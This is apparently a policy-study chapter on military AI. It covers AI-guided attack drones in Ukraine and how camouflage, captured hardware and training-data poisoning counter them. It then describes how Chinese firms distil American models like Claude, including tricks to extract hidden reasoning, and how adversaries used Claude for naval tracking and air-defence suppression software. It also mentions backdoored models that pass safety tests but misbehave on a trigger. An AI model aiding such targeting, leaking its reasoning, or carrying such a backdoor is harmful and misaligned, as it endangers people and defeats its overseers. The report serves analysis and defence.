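Pilots steer most small attack drones by live video, which is why soldiers call them first-person-view (FPV) drones. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that carry the video and the pilot's commands, and a drone that loses them usually crashes. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot tends to lose control in the last few seconds of an attack. Onboard guidance takes over for those seconds. CSIS describes how this works with the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems:

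1. The pilot enters a PIN code and flies towards the target area, watching the video and a reading of signal quality.
2. If jamming begins on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise-control mode, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through.
3. The pilot finds a target on the screen and locks the system on to it, ideally from outside the jammer's range.
4. The software tracks the chosen point in the video and steers the drone into it. The pilot can make small corrections if the link still works, but the attack continues without them.

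Software of this kind could once recognise a target from only about 300 metres, at the edge of the jammer's reach. By early 2025 its average recognition range in combat was about a kilometre. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses a 300-metre jamming zone in eleven seconds, so the software only has to track one object for that long. This helps explain why the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law can sell a guidance module, with its camera and computer, for $50 to $100.

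Drones that fly hundreds of kilometres can navigate without GPS by using software that compares the camera's view of roads, rivers and hills with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). They need this to cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border.

### Hit rates with and without AI guidance

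In the summer of 2024 a Ukrainian official said that the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to 30 to 50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Front-line operators told CSIS that the rate was 10 to 15 per cent for most missions with cheap FPV drones, and that only highly skilled pilots managed 30 to 50 per cent. CSIS reported a success rate of around 70 to 80 per cent for drones with AI guidance on the final approach. Units that had needed eight or nine drones to hit a target could often do it with one or two.

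These estimates come from interviews, some with companies that sell the guidance, rather than from a trial that sent guided and unguided drones against the same targets. Success is also loosely defined, since a guided drone will probably hit the tank but may miss the weak spot where a hit would destroy it. Compared with a skilled pilot, the gain is closer to double than to fivefold. *Forbes* (2025), Euromaidan Press' summary of that magazine's reporting, contrasts the developers' claim of 80 per cent with the mixed results of a National Guard drone commander who had tested the technology. Russia's figures deserve at least as much caution. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) records that by mid-2024 Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 per cent for the Lancet, an attack drone that uses smuggled Nvidia computers to help it find targets.

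Large-scale use is more persuasive than any of these percentages. In 2024 Ukraine ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built. As late as June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War published an assessment titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. A year later, Axe (2026) judged in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI guidance had largely solved the jamming problem. It had spread to short-range FPV drones in 2025 and, in 2026, to fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes far behind the front.

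The American-made Hornet, the best known of the longer-range drones, costs about $6,000 and can fly more than 200 kilometres. In September 2026 a defence source told the publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of their strikes had relied on AI guidance. Radio Svoboda's *86% БпЛА долетают до цели. Цели украинской кампании middle strikes* reported that 86 per cent of the drones in this campaign reached their targets, though a drone that reaches its target does not necessarily destroy it. Ukraine would be unlikely to keep sending thousands of drones a month if Russia had found an effective countermeasure.

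### Jammed radios and blinded cameras

Jamming has reduced the effectiveness of drones more than anything else in this war, and AI was only one response to it. In 2024 both armies began to use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so have no radio link to jam. This solution was far simpler than AI guidance and arrived before AI guidance was common. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the cable made much of the earlier contest between drones and jammers obsolete.

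CSIS found that fog, rain, snow and darkness make camera guidance less reliable at the front, and that dense towns confuse both the software and its operators. An enemy can also blind the camera with smoke, or with a laser, as researchers have done in tests. A better vision model helps little when the camera records nothing useful, so the usual remedy is another sensor, such as a thermal camera.

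Some systems become ineffective because their designers prepared for a different war. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to army requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers quickly defeated it in 2022. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than thirty times over the next two years and built a replacement that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS at up to 300 metres, whereas an earlier version of the navigation system worked only below 30 metres.

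Russia's satellite-guided bombs are a useful comparison because they recovered from jamming without AI. Journalists at Texty.org.ua counted craters in satellite images, and Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports their results. In an area near Selydove in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters lay outside open fields, in places where troops are more likely to shelter. Random bombing would have put about 218 there, so the actual number was only 1.3 times that expected by chance. Near Huliaipole between May and July 2026, it was roughly two to three and a half times that expected by chance.

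The journalists credit better antennas, which can pick out the satellite signal despite jamming. Russia had moved from four-element to eight-element antennas by March 2024 and to twelve elements by April 2025, and it is now mass-producing a version with sixteen. Accuracy fell slightly between May and July 2026, perhaps because Ukraine's jammers were catching up. The measure is rough because nobody outside the Russian air force knows where the pilots were aiming, and the two areas may have differed in other ways. But the improvement is large enough to suggest that a weapon can regain much of its lost effectiveness in about a year if upgrades can be manufactured.

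### Paint, tyres and decoys

A vision model learns from labelled pictures and is least accurate on objects that look unlike those pictures. In 2023 Russian crews began laying tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many vision models had trouble recognising a plane with tyres on it, according to RFE/RL. Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on concrete, and both armies put out inflatable tanks and false guns. Such deception is well documented in the war, but its exact effect on hit rates is not.

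In the spring of 2026 Hornet drones began destroying Russian supply trucks, and by the end of May some of the trucks had black-and-white stripes. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the stripes could work because the trucks no longer resembled the images used to train the drones' AI. He expected any one pattern to help only briefly, because Ukraine would retrain its models on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. Russia would then change the paint, and the cycle would start again. A truck with a swirling pattern soon appeared.

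A Ukrainian officer quoted by UNITED24 Media said the striped paint on Russian trucks would not stop his forces from burning them. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) adds that the paint's effect depends on the sensors, the algorithms and whether the system includes thermal cameras. A thermal camera could still detect a hot engine under striped paint, unless the paint also reduces the heat the engine gives off.

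Whether striped paint protects a truck probably depends even more on who chooses the target. The Hornet's software may flag a vehicle, but an operator reportedly selects it before the drone attacks, and a person can easily recognise a truck with stripes. The paint may therefore hide a truck from the software's search but offer little protection once an operator has selected it. A drone that finds and selects targets without an operator would be harder to jam but easier to fool. Russia may already have one. CSIS (2026) reports that the V2U drones Ukraine has intercepted lack the parts an operator would need to control them, though CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* states that no one has yet fielded a fully autonomous drone.

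Developers could also train a model to recognise vehicles more broadly, so that repainting them would be less effective as a disguise. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy warns that a model trained this way to find military buses might also attack school buses. Developers therefore have to keep the range of targets narrow, which means that disguises can still work.

Models can become outdated even without deception. In 2022 Avengers, a team now inside Ukraine's defence ministry, trained its first models on footage from cameras along major roads, where Russian columns were passing. Then Russia withdrew from northern Ukraine, its vehicles stopped moving freely along most roads, and the models became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which vehicles appeared at different sizes and angles.

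### Captured drones

Any drone that fails to explode may give the enemy a sample to study. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that Russian forces have collected the remains of many Hornets. According to Euromaidan Press, they have reverse-engineered the hardware but not the software that makes it effective. Russian engineers also studied captured Bumblebees, another AI-guided type, and Ruzic quotes their praise for components of "the highest quality". Ukraine's knowledge of the Russian V2U likewise comes from taking apart intercepted drones.

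An enemy who captures an AI-guided drone can learn from its software as well as its hardware. Thakur, a retired Indian Air Force pilot, points out that an autonomous drone, unlike a human pilot who carries his tactics in his head, stores them on chips, from which an enemy may be able to learn how it evades defences. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to prevent this. CSIS concluded that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks but that encryption greatly slows attempts to match its software. The VGI-9's targeting functions do not work without a PIN code, which serves a similar purpose.

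Engineers who can get a captured drone running may be able to get around these protections without decrypting anything, by showing its camera pictures of differently painted trucks and seeing which ones the software misses. Much Ukrainian guidance software starts from open-source vision models, which Russia can download. The drone's advantage lies in many small improvements that its makers are still changing, so stealing the software would gain Russia less than stealing a frontier model would.

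### False data in later training

An enemy might also try to corrupt the next version's training data. Researchers have shown in laboratories that a fairly small number of doctored or mislabelled images can teach a vision model to overlook or misidentify an object. Some Ukrainian developers train on public material, including pictures from social media, so Russia could post altered pictures of its vehicles in the hope that developers will collect them. It could also put out decoys, hoping that tired analysts will label them as real tanks.

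If this succeeded in war, outsiders would struggle to recognise it. The attacker would keep quiet, and the victim might blame bad weather or a careless pilot for the missed targets. Ukraine's defence ministry gets some protection from common labelling rules and a separate set of test images that its models never train on. Those images include vehicles in odd colours, under nets and hidden in bushes. A model that had learned something false would probably do worse on them, unless the attacker had designed the fault to appear only with an unusual marking absent from the test images.

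### How long an advantage lasts

Nobody has measured every cycle of method and countermeasure in this war, but dates from several sources give a rough idea of how long different kinds of change take:

| Change | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Ukraine collects enough recordings to teach its acoustic sensors the sound of a new drone | 1 week |
| An enemy copies the hardware of a captured drone | A few weeks |
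| Striped Russian trucks appear after early reports of Hornet attacks on convoys | 6 weeks |
| Russian bombs go from eight-element to twelve-element antennas | 13 months |
| Ukraine goes from starting work on AI guidance to using it widely on FPV drones | 1½ to 2 years |

The six weeks run from 17 April, the date of a report on the attacks, *Ukraine's New Secret Weapon Is Blasting Russian Truck Convoys* (Axe, 2026), to 30 May, the date of a report on the painting cited in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. Both the attacks and the painting may have begun earlier. The last figure is counted from mid-2023, when developers began working on AI to defeat jamming, according to *The Tech Took Years To Get Here* (Axe, 2026). Kostiuk and colleagues divide the development of aerial drones into eight phases over four years, an average of six months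 each.

The quickest countermeasures in the table seem to have had the smallest effects. German controllers needed only three days to adapt to radar foil in 1943, and Russian crews can paint a truck in an afternoon, but Hornets kept hitting trucks all summer. Jamming had a much larger effect on drones, and Ukraine needed about two years to overcome it with AI. An eight-month lead over a rival would have ended long before then. But guided FPV drones have been widely used since 2025, and Russia has not found an electronic countermeasure as effective against them as jamming was against earlier drones.

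Russian state media disputes that the Hornet is still doing well. On 30 September, Куницына (2026), in *ВСУ резко снизили применение на фронте дронов Hornet*, quoted a Russian air-defence officer who used to see up to 15 Hornets a day in his brigade's area and now saw as little as a tenth of that. He thought the drones' combat results or a switch to a new version might explain the fall. His account concerns one part of the front, so it can be true without contradicting the total of 10,000 given to Janes. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, wrote in September that mid-range drones remained effective in some of the heaviest fighting.

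The most lasting countermeasures may have little to do with AI. As drones became harder to jam, both armies turned to guns, improvised armour and small interceptor drones, which work whether a person or a computer is steering the attacking drone. Russia has also begun sending faster, jet-powered drones, just as Ukraine was getting better at stopping the slower ones.

Combat has therefore made particular methods much less effective, sometimes within weeks, but drones can still recognise a vehicle and steer into it. A state that fields AI should expect its current methods to lose their effectiveness, and it will keep this general ability only as long as it can revise the software, which requires fresh data from the front.

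### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has more battlefield training data than any of its allies. *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a growing collection of millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. The ministry already uses the collection to train the models that find targets for Delta, Ukraine's battle management system. According to a Ukrainian deputy minister, the Avengers software was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week by September 2024.

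Combat footage includes smoke, damaged vehicles, poor camera images and drivers who swerve at the last moment. A laboratory could film tanks from drones, but it would struggle to reproduce how thousands of crews behave when they are trying to stay alive. Combat data also reaches developers quickly. When a new Russian drone appears, the makers of Zvook, a network of microphones that detects aircraft, need about a week to record enough of its sound, and they then update every station remotely.

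In March 2026 Ukraine offered to let its allies train models on the footage. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) explains that partners can train their models on the ministry's platform but cannot take the videos away, and that Ukraine can change or withdraw their access. These terms stop an ally from copying everything once and losing interest. Ukraine cannot build frontier models, so it offers their developers data they lack and hopes to get advanced technology and continued support in return.

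The arrangement suits a war in which methods quickly become outdated. A partner who leaves with a trained model keeps most of its immediate value, but the model will not have been trained on later Russian countermeasures, such as new paint. Those countermeasures therefore help keep Ukraine's data valuable. Steckler and Winter-Levy see limits to Ukraine's bargaining power, since the data will lose value as warfare changes, artificial footage is improving, and the United States and Israel have their own combat records. They think those records are a poor substitute because most come from overhead surveillance and campaigns against weaker enemies.

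The data's effect on performance is harder to judge. The rise in recognition range from 300 metres to a kilometre is probably the best measured gain, but better cameras and chips may account for some of it. When the ministry announced its offer, it did not say how much a partner's model would improve. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, trained its software on public data and says it still locks on to targets from a kilometre away. Combat data may therefore matter less for steering into an obvious tank than for finding a small, half-hidden one in poor footage, which is Avengers' main focus.

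For a state deciding whether to field its own AI, these gains are the benefit that *d* stands for in the formula for the lead. They are gains in drone guidance, so it would be a mistake to count them as months of progress towards better frontier models. Allies can also get some of these gains without going to war. American and German companies have repeatedly changed their drones after trials in Ukraine, and the Hornet gives its American makers thousands of real attacks to learn from. The drawback is that Russia captures some of the drones and can study the same attacks.

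### Small wars as testing grounds

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that smaller wars are more dangerous than they look because they speed up the development and spread of military AI. This, the paper argues, feeds an arms race that could make war between great powers more likely. It considers the first claim close to certain and the second an open question. The paper counts wars between a great power and a weaker state as smaller wars, so its argument covers Ukraine.

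Russia, China, Iran and North Korea share battlefield lessons, develop weapons together and help each other avoid sanctions. By one estimate, about four-fifths of the key electronic parts in Russia's drones come from China. North Korea has promised as many as 12,000 workers for a Russian drone factory at Alabuga. Iran provided the design of the Shahed attack drone under a production deal that CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* values at $1.75 billion. Lessons from the drone's use in Ukraine then shaped weapons that Iran gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

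These examples are good evidence that the four countries exchange drones, parts and labour, but much weaker evidence that they exchange AI, because none involves a trained model or the data to make one. Kempkey and colleagues find a similar gap among criminal groups that learn from wars, where human skill has so far spread but AI knowledge has not. However, Kostiuk and colleagues warn that NATO could fall behind because battlefield data is being used to train both Russian and Chinese models. If China is getting footage from Russia's side of the front, it can gain some of the experience of a major war without fielding anything of its own, which would affect the balance of power more than another shipment of motors would.

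Ukraine's partners are also learning from its experience. A Ukrainian company, SkyFall, won the first phase of an American drone competition worth more than $1 billion in contracts. The Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group started with $225 million in late 2025, and its 2027 budget request was about $54 billion. Ukraine's example surely contributed to the increase, but so did China's industry and the war in Iran, and no one can say how much the Pentagon would have requested without Ukraine's example.

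The second step is weaker. Cheap drones have so far inflicted ruinous losses on massed armoured attacks, which ought to discourage invasions. If AI later favours the attacker, each side may fear waiting, and Kempkey and colleagues cite research finding that arms races between established rivals tend to go with a higher risk of war. They also take seriously the analyst Paul Scharre's 2021 objection that military AI is too broad a technology, and spending on it too low, to count as an arms race. A request for $54 billion makes his point about spending harder to defend, though buying more weapons does not make war inevitable.

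Ukraine is therefore strong evidence that war speeds up the spread of military technology, but only weak evidence that this spread will lead to a war between great powers. Rivals have learned there about cheap drones and how to stop them. The drones' wreckage has not contained the frontier models that a leading state might prefer to keep for research, because a drone's chip is too small to hold one.

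## How rivals copy American AI models

American companies sell access to most of their frontier models over the internet, so a rival can study one without capturing any equipment. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), accounts working for Alibaba, a Chinese company, had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude in three months. As far as outsiders know, nothing comparable has leaked from Maven or any other military system. If copying is shrinking the American lead, most of the loss probably comes from selling access to the models commercially.

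### How distillation works

In distillation, developers call the stronger model the "teacher" and the one they train on its answers the "student". In that report and in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic described how Chinese companies distil Claude without permission:

1. The copier gets access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese companies go through resellers that run thousands of accounts under false names. One reseller ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests to hide it.
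2. It sends tasks. These may be tens of thousands of variations on one kind of problem, such as data analysis, or conversations that the copier's customers have had with its own models.
3. It saves what comes back, which includes answers, code and, if possible, the reasoning Claude writes out before it answers. It may also ask Claude to grade answers, and use the grades in training.
4. It removes the bad examples and cleans up the rest, sometimes with Claude's help.
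5. It trains the student to respond to similar tasks in the same way.

A copying experiment can be quite small. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters found their paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026).

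Copiers most want a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested how much it helps them by training student models on records from Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes a copy worse, but the copy is still quite capable.

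Chinese companies have worked hard to recover hidden reasoning. One sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign on the tricks that worked. Another asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. Claude normally returns a coded reference in place of its raw reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

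The student model does not get the teacher's weights or its full range of abilities. It also tends to lose the teacher's safeguards, which makes it more dangerous in general but matters little to an army. The copier doesn't learn how to build the next teacher, so it has to copy again to keep up. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. But a copier can switch to a new model very quickly. When Anthropic released one during a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

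### The allegations of 2026

In February Anthropic made its first detailed accusation, reporting that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors, most of them based in China, of industrial-scale copying (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In June Anthropic told two senators that accounts linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026).

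Anthropic's September figures were much larger. They cover different periods, so the daily averages, calculated from the totals, are easier to compare:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at minimum | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
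| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not all of these exchanges were new training material. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, while saving exchanges for training.

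In a joint advisory on 8 September, America's NSA (electronic spying), CISA (civilian cyber defence) and FBI (federal investigations) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best model on general sale.

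The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Anthropic's records still support the charge that Chinese companies copied on a huge scale, but the error is a reason to be cautious about the agencies' broader claim that copying is the core of those companies' strategy.

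China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Chinese officials have also accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and American companies of similar practices. Moonshot has denied that it built Kimi K3 through distillation. Chinese regulators were milder in private talks in Chengdu in July, where they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing ones.

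### How much distillation explains

American officials and people close to the Chinese companies disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side estimated its effect in months. The only such estimate is still a guess by Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic that the American lead would be eighteen months without distillation.

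Counting exchanges cannot settle the dispute because nobody knows how much research time each one saves. The American official's view probably goes too far, because a company needs good engineers and a strong model of its own to use the copied data. But Alibaba is unlikely to have kept thousands of fake accounts running if the data saved it little time.

The defences Anthropic has added since may provide better evidence. The company now stops new accounts from editing the conversation that leads up to Claude's reasoning, blocks suspicious requests and charges for blocked attempts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that copiers now collect 90 to 99 per cent less data. If distillation is the main source of Chinese progress and the other American companies add similar defences, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027.

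They may not, even if Anthropic's estimate is right. A tenth of Alibaba's total for May to July would still be about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic reported for all three companies in February. Anthropic's own research found that a copier could make large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Copiers can also switch to other models. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

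That last case makes copying a problem for the government as well as for each company. Copiers are paying customers, and Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing them. When a company turns them away, a less careful competitor gains the sales, and the United States still loses some of its lead.

### Papers, published weights and leaks

Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from published research, without querying American models. Kyle Dotterrer, an army captain writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that ideas in AI now spread within months or even weeks. Researchers openly published both the transformer design behind today's language models and the technique of having a model reason step by step. New AI papers on the main preprint site rose from about 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025.

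Many developers also publish the weights of their models for anyone to download and adapt. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, volunteers produced improved versions within weeks. DeepSeek built R1 partly on Western research, and other Chinese companies then built on R1.

Research methods can also leak. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers designed their models. A laboratory with enough chips may gain more from a method than from a stolen model, because it can also use the method to train its next model.

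China would make progress even if nothing leaked. Dotterrer cites an analysis of R1's roughly 200 authors that found nearly all had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half of them had studied only in China. Researchers this good will discover some American methods independently and have ideas that the Americans lack.

Dotterrer concludes that the advantage goes to whoever fields new AI fastest, since no one can keep the ideas to themselves for long. He is right about ideas already in print. The newest methods may spread more slowly, because companies now have strong reasons to keep them secret. Anthropic, for example, removed details from METR's assessment that could have helped competitors. A state that wants to protect such methods has to stop its researchers from publishing them, because refusing to field the model would not keep a published method secret.

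### How far China trails

Estimates of the American lead range from about three months to nine, partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models on an index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models, in the US government's own tests | About 8 months |
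| Chhabra of Anthropic | China's overall position, in his judgement | 6 to 9 months |
| Modern War Institute | The best models with published weights and the best models of all | 3 months |

Unlike the other figures, the three-month figure covers open-weight models from any country, so it does not measure China's position. It is more useful for judging what a small state or an armed group could get. Dotterrer adds that frontier abilities reach consumer-grade hardware within a year.

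Chinese models are also closer to American ones in some skills than in others. Kimi K3, for example, did much better at coding than at hacking. Copying could explain this, since copiers concentrated on coding and reasoning, and Anthropic's safeguards made Fable's hacking skills harder to copy. But Moonshot may instead have worked harder on coding because customers pay for it. Either way, a general benchmark that weights coding heavily will make China look closer to the US in cyber war than it is.

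Benchmark comparisons usually cover only models that outsiders can use. American companies test and use new models internally for months before releasing them. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model that had performed at gold-medal level on the world's leading mathematics competition, but did not plan to release it for months. If the United States keeps a model internal for four months and the best released Chinese model trails released American ones by eight, the internal model is about a year ahead of anything China has released. The true lead is smaller than that if Chinese companies also hold back good models. About eight months remains the best single estimate of the American lead, but it covers only released models.

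### What copying cannot supply

A copied model still has to run on the copier's own chips. According to IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, which uses Epoch AI's 2025 figures, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15 per cent. If both had equally good models, the United States could run about five copies for every one that China runs. That would matter a great deal if the copies were doing research or looking for flaws in military software.

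The compute gap also limits how fast a rival can advance by itself. Under the earlier formula for the lead, with the middle value for how strongly progress depends on compute, a country with a fifth of the chips would do research at about 45 per cent of the leader's speed. The American lead should then have grown steadily since 2023, but it has stayed at roughly seven or eight months. Distillation, published research or cleverer use of scarce chips could have made up the difference, or progress may depend less on compute than the formula assumes. The steady lead is probably the best argument that China borrows much of its progress, but it does not show how much comes from copied answers and how much from published ideas.

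China might narrow the compute gap. In December 2025 the White House let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, when 18 of the world's 20 largest AI clusters mainly used chips of that generation. China also has more than twice America's electricity generating capacity. In November 2026, however, Washington announced that it would further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips. Anthropic supports such controls and points out that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. It has an obvious commercial interest, but the argument is sound, because a copier still has to train and run the student model.

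### Sale, classified use and internal research

Selling a model exposes it to far more study than using it in war does. On an average day this summer, Alibaba's accounts had more than a hundred exchanges with Claude for every target American forces struck in the whole Iran campaign.

On a classified network, only cleared users can send a model questions. A rival would need a spy among them, who might copy hundreds of answers but could hardly send a million questions unnoticed. Fielding a model there mainly shows rivals how the military organises its work around AI, as the publicity about Maven showed China. A model used only by its developer reveals even less, unless someone steals it.

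The best evidence for this distinction comes from Anthropic's strongest models, the Mythos models, which it offers only to selected organisations. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil them, although seven Chinese laboratories had targeted the models it sells to the general public. Anthropic may have missed some attempts, but this difference is what one would expect if copiers target models that are easy to access.

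In the formula's example, the leader lost three months of its lead because a rival watched or copied a fielded model. Three months is probably too high for a model on a guarded classified network and may be too low for one on general sale. A government worried about distillation would therefore do better to delay the sale of a model than to keep it from its own intelligence agencies. But delay is expensive, because sales help pay for the next model. Fielding a model adds little to the damage if a company already sells it to everyone, as Anthropic did with the Claude models that China copied.

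### Security against a state thief

Keeping a model internal protects it from distillation but makes it more attractive to steal. AI Frontiers points out that a rival who waits for a public release before stealing the model remains a follower, whereas one who wants to reach the frontier has to steal an internal model from the laboratory. Such a theft could erase the owner's lead in models in a day, and if the stolen model can do AI research, the thief can also use it for that research around the clock.

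RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels of security for such models in 2024. Level one should stop amateurs, and level two professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level three adds criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level four the routine operations of leading spy agencies. Level five is meant to stop a foreign state that makes the theft a top priority and sends its best people. The measures needed at that level, which AI Frontiers compares to those that protect nuclear weapons, include isolated networks that would cut researchers off from many of their usual tools.

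In 2025 Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as aligned with level two, which would not be enough against Chinese intelligence. Careless insiders are also a danger. In July 2025 a member of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting team, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. The leak did not expose the models' weights, but a rival could have used the access for distillation.

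AI Frontiers expects level-five security to cost more than any single company could afford and to slow its research. Suppose it slows the leader by a tenth, which is an invented number. In the formula's example of a state that keeps its AI for internal research, the lead after a year would be 7.8 months instead of 9.6. If a theft would wipe out the lead, the extra security is worth the delay when it removes a theft risk of more than about 19 per cent. Nobody knows the real risk, but one in five seems quite possible for a company at level two facing a determined state. Competition still discourages companies from accepting the delay, since one that slows down for security may lose to one that does not, and the government has a stronger reason than they do to pay for level five.

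A spy with enough access could also sabotage the model. In 2024, researchers trained models that passed every safety test but misbehaved when given a particular trigger. If a sabotaged model were kept for research and helped train its successors, it could pass such a fault on to them.

### Adversaries as customers

Adversaries can also use a public model without copying it. In September Anthropic reported that it had shut down an Iran-linked account that was using Claude to gather information on the US Navy. With Claude's help, the user had built a program that tracked naval positions from public sources, according to Prokerala's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026). The material included ships' transponder identifiers, the names of American personnel taken from captions on military photographs, and scripts for searching commercial satellite images. Claude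 also helped the user list known weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and research other shipboard systems.

CBS News reported in March that American forces had used Claude in their attack on Iran, so both sides used the same company's models. The Americans had far more to gain because they could combine Claude with secret intelligence and had enough aircraft and missiles to act on it. Anthropic could not tell whether Iran had used any of the account's work in an operation.

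A user linked to China's Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to build software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. The software ranked targets and assigned aircraft to them. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Hackers whom Anthropic connects to Russian state espionage used AI throughout a campaign in which they stole the complete development kit for a drone vision system. Stealing the kit avoided the problem Russian engineers face with captured Ukrainian drones, whose software is encrypted.

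Chinese military researchers have also used distillation to get around secrecy rules. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, describes a cyber unit that could not put classified material into a foreign model. The unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely on military networks. GPT-3.5 was already old when the unit published its work last year, so an army evidently does not need a frontier model for every task.

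An American company that sells its model to the world can see what customers ask it, an advantage the United States would not get from an internal model. When DeepSeek secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic received working credentials for a Russian government database and the specifications of a Chinese company's flagship AI programme, both of which American intelligence agencies would have had to work hard to get.

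Anthropic can ban a hostile user's account but cannot take back what the user has already made. By the time Anthropic banned one group developing guided weapons, the group had built simulation software that no longer needed Claude. The Chinese user who was planning attacks on Taiwan's air defences had already connected his software to a model on his own network. Such users can switch to Chinese models that are about eight months behind the American ones, so a ban denies them only that eight-month lead.

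## Restricted access to Claude Mythos and its use by the NSA

Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding software flaws to sell to the public. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would give the model only to organisations that build or protect important software. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, was reportedly using it within two weeks. In June an order from another part of the American government cut off some NSA staff from the next version.

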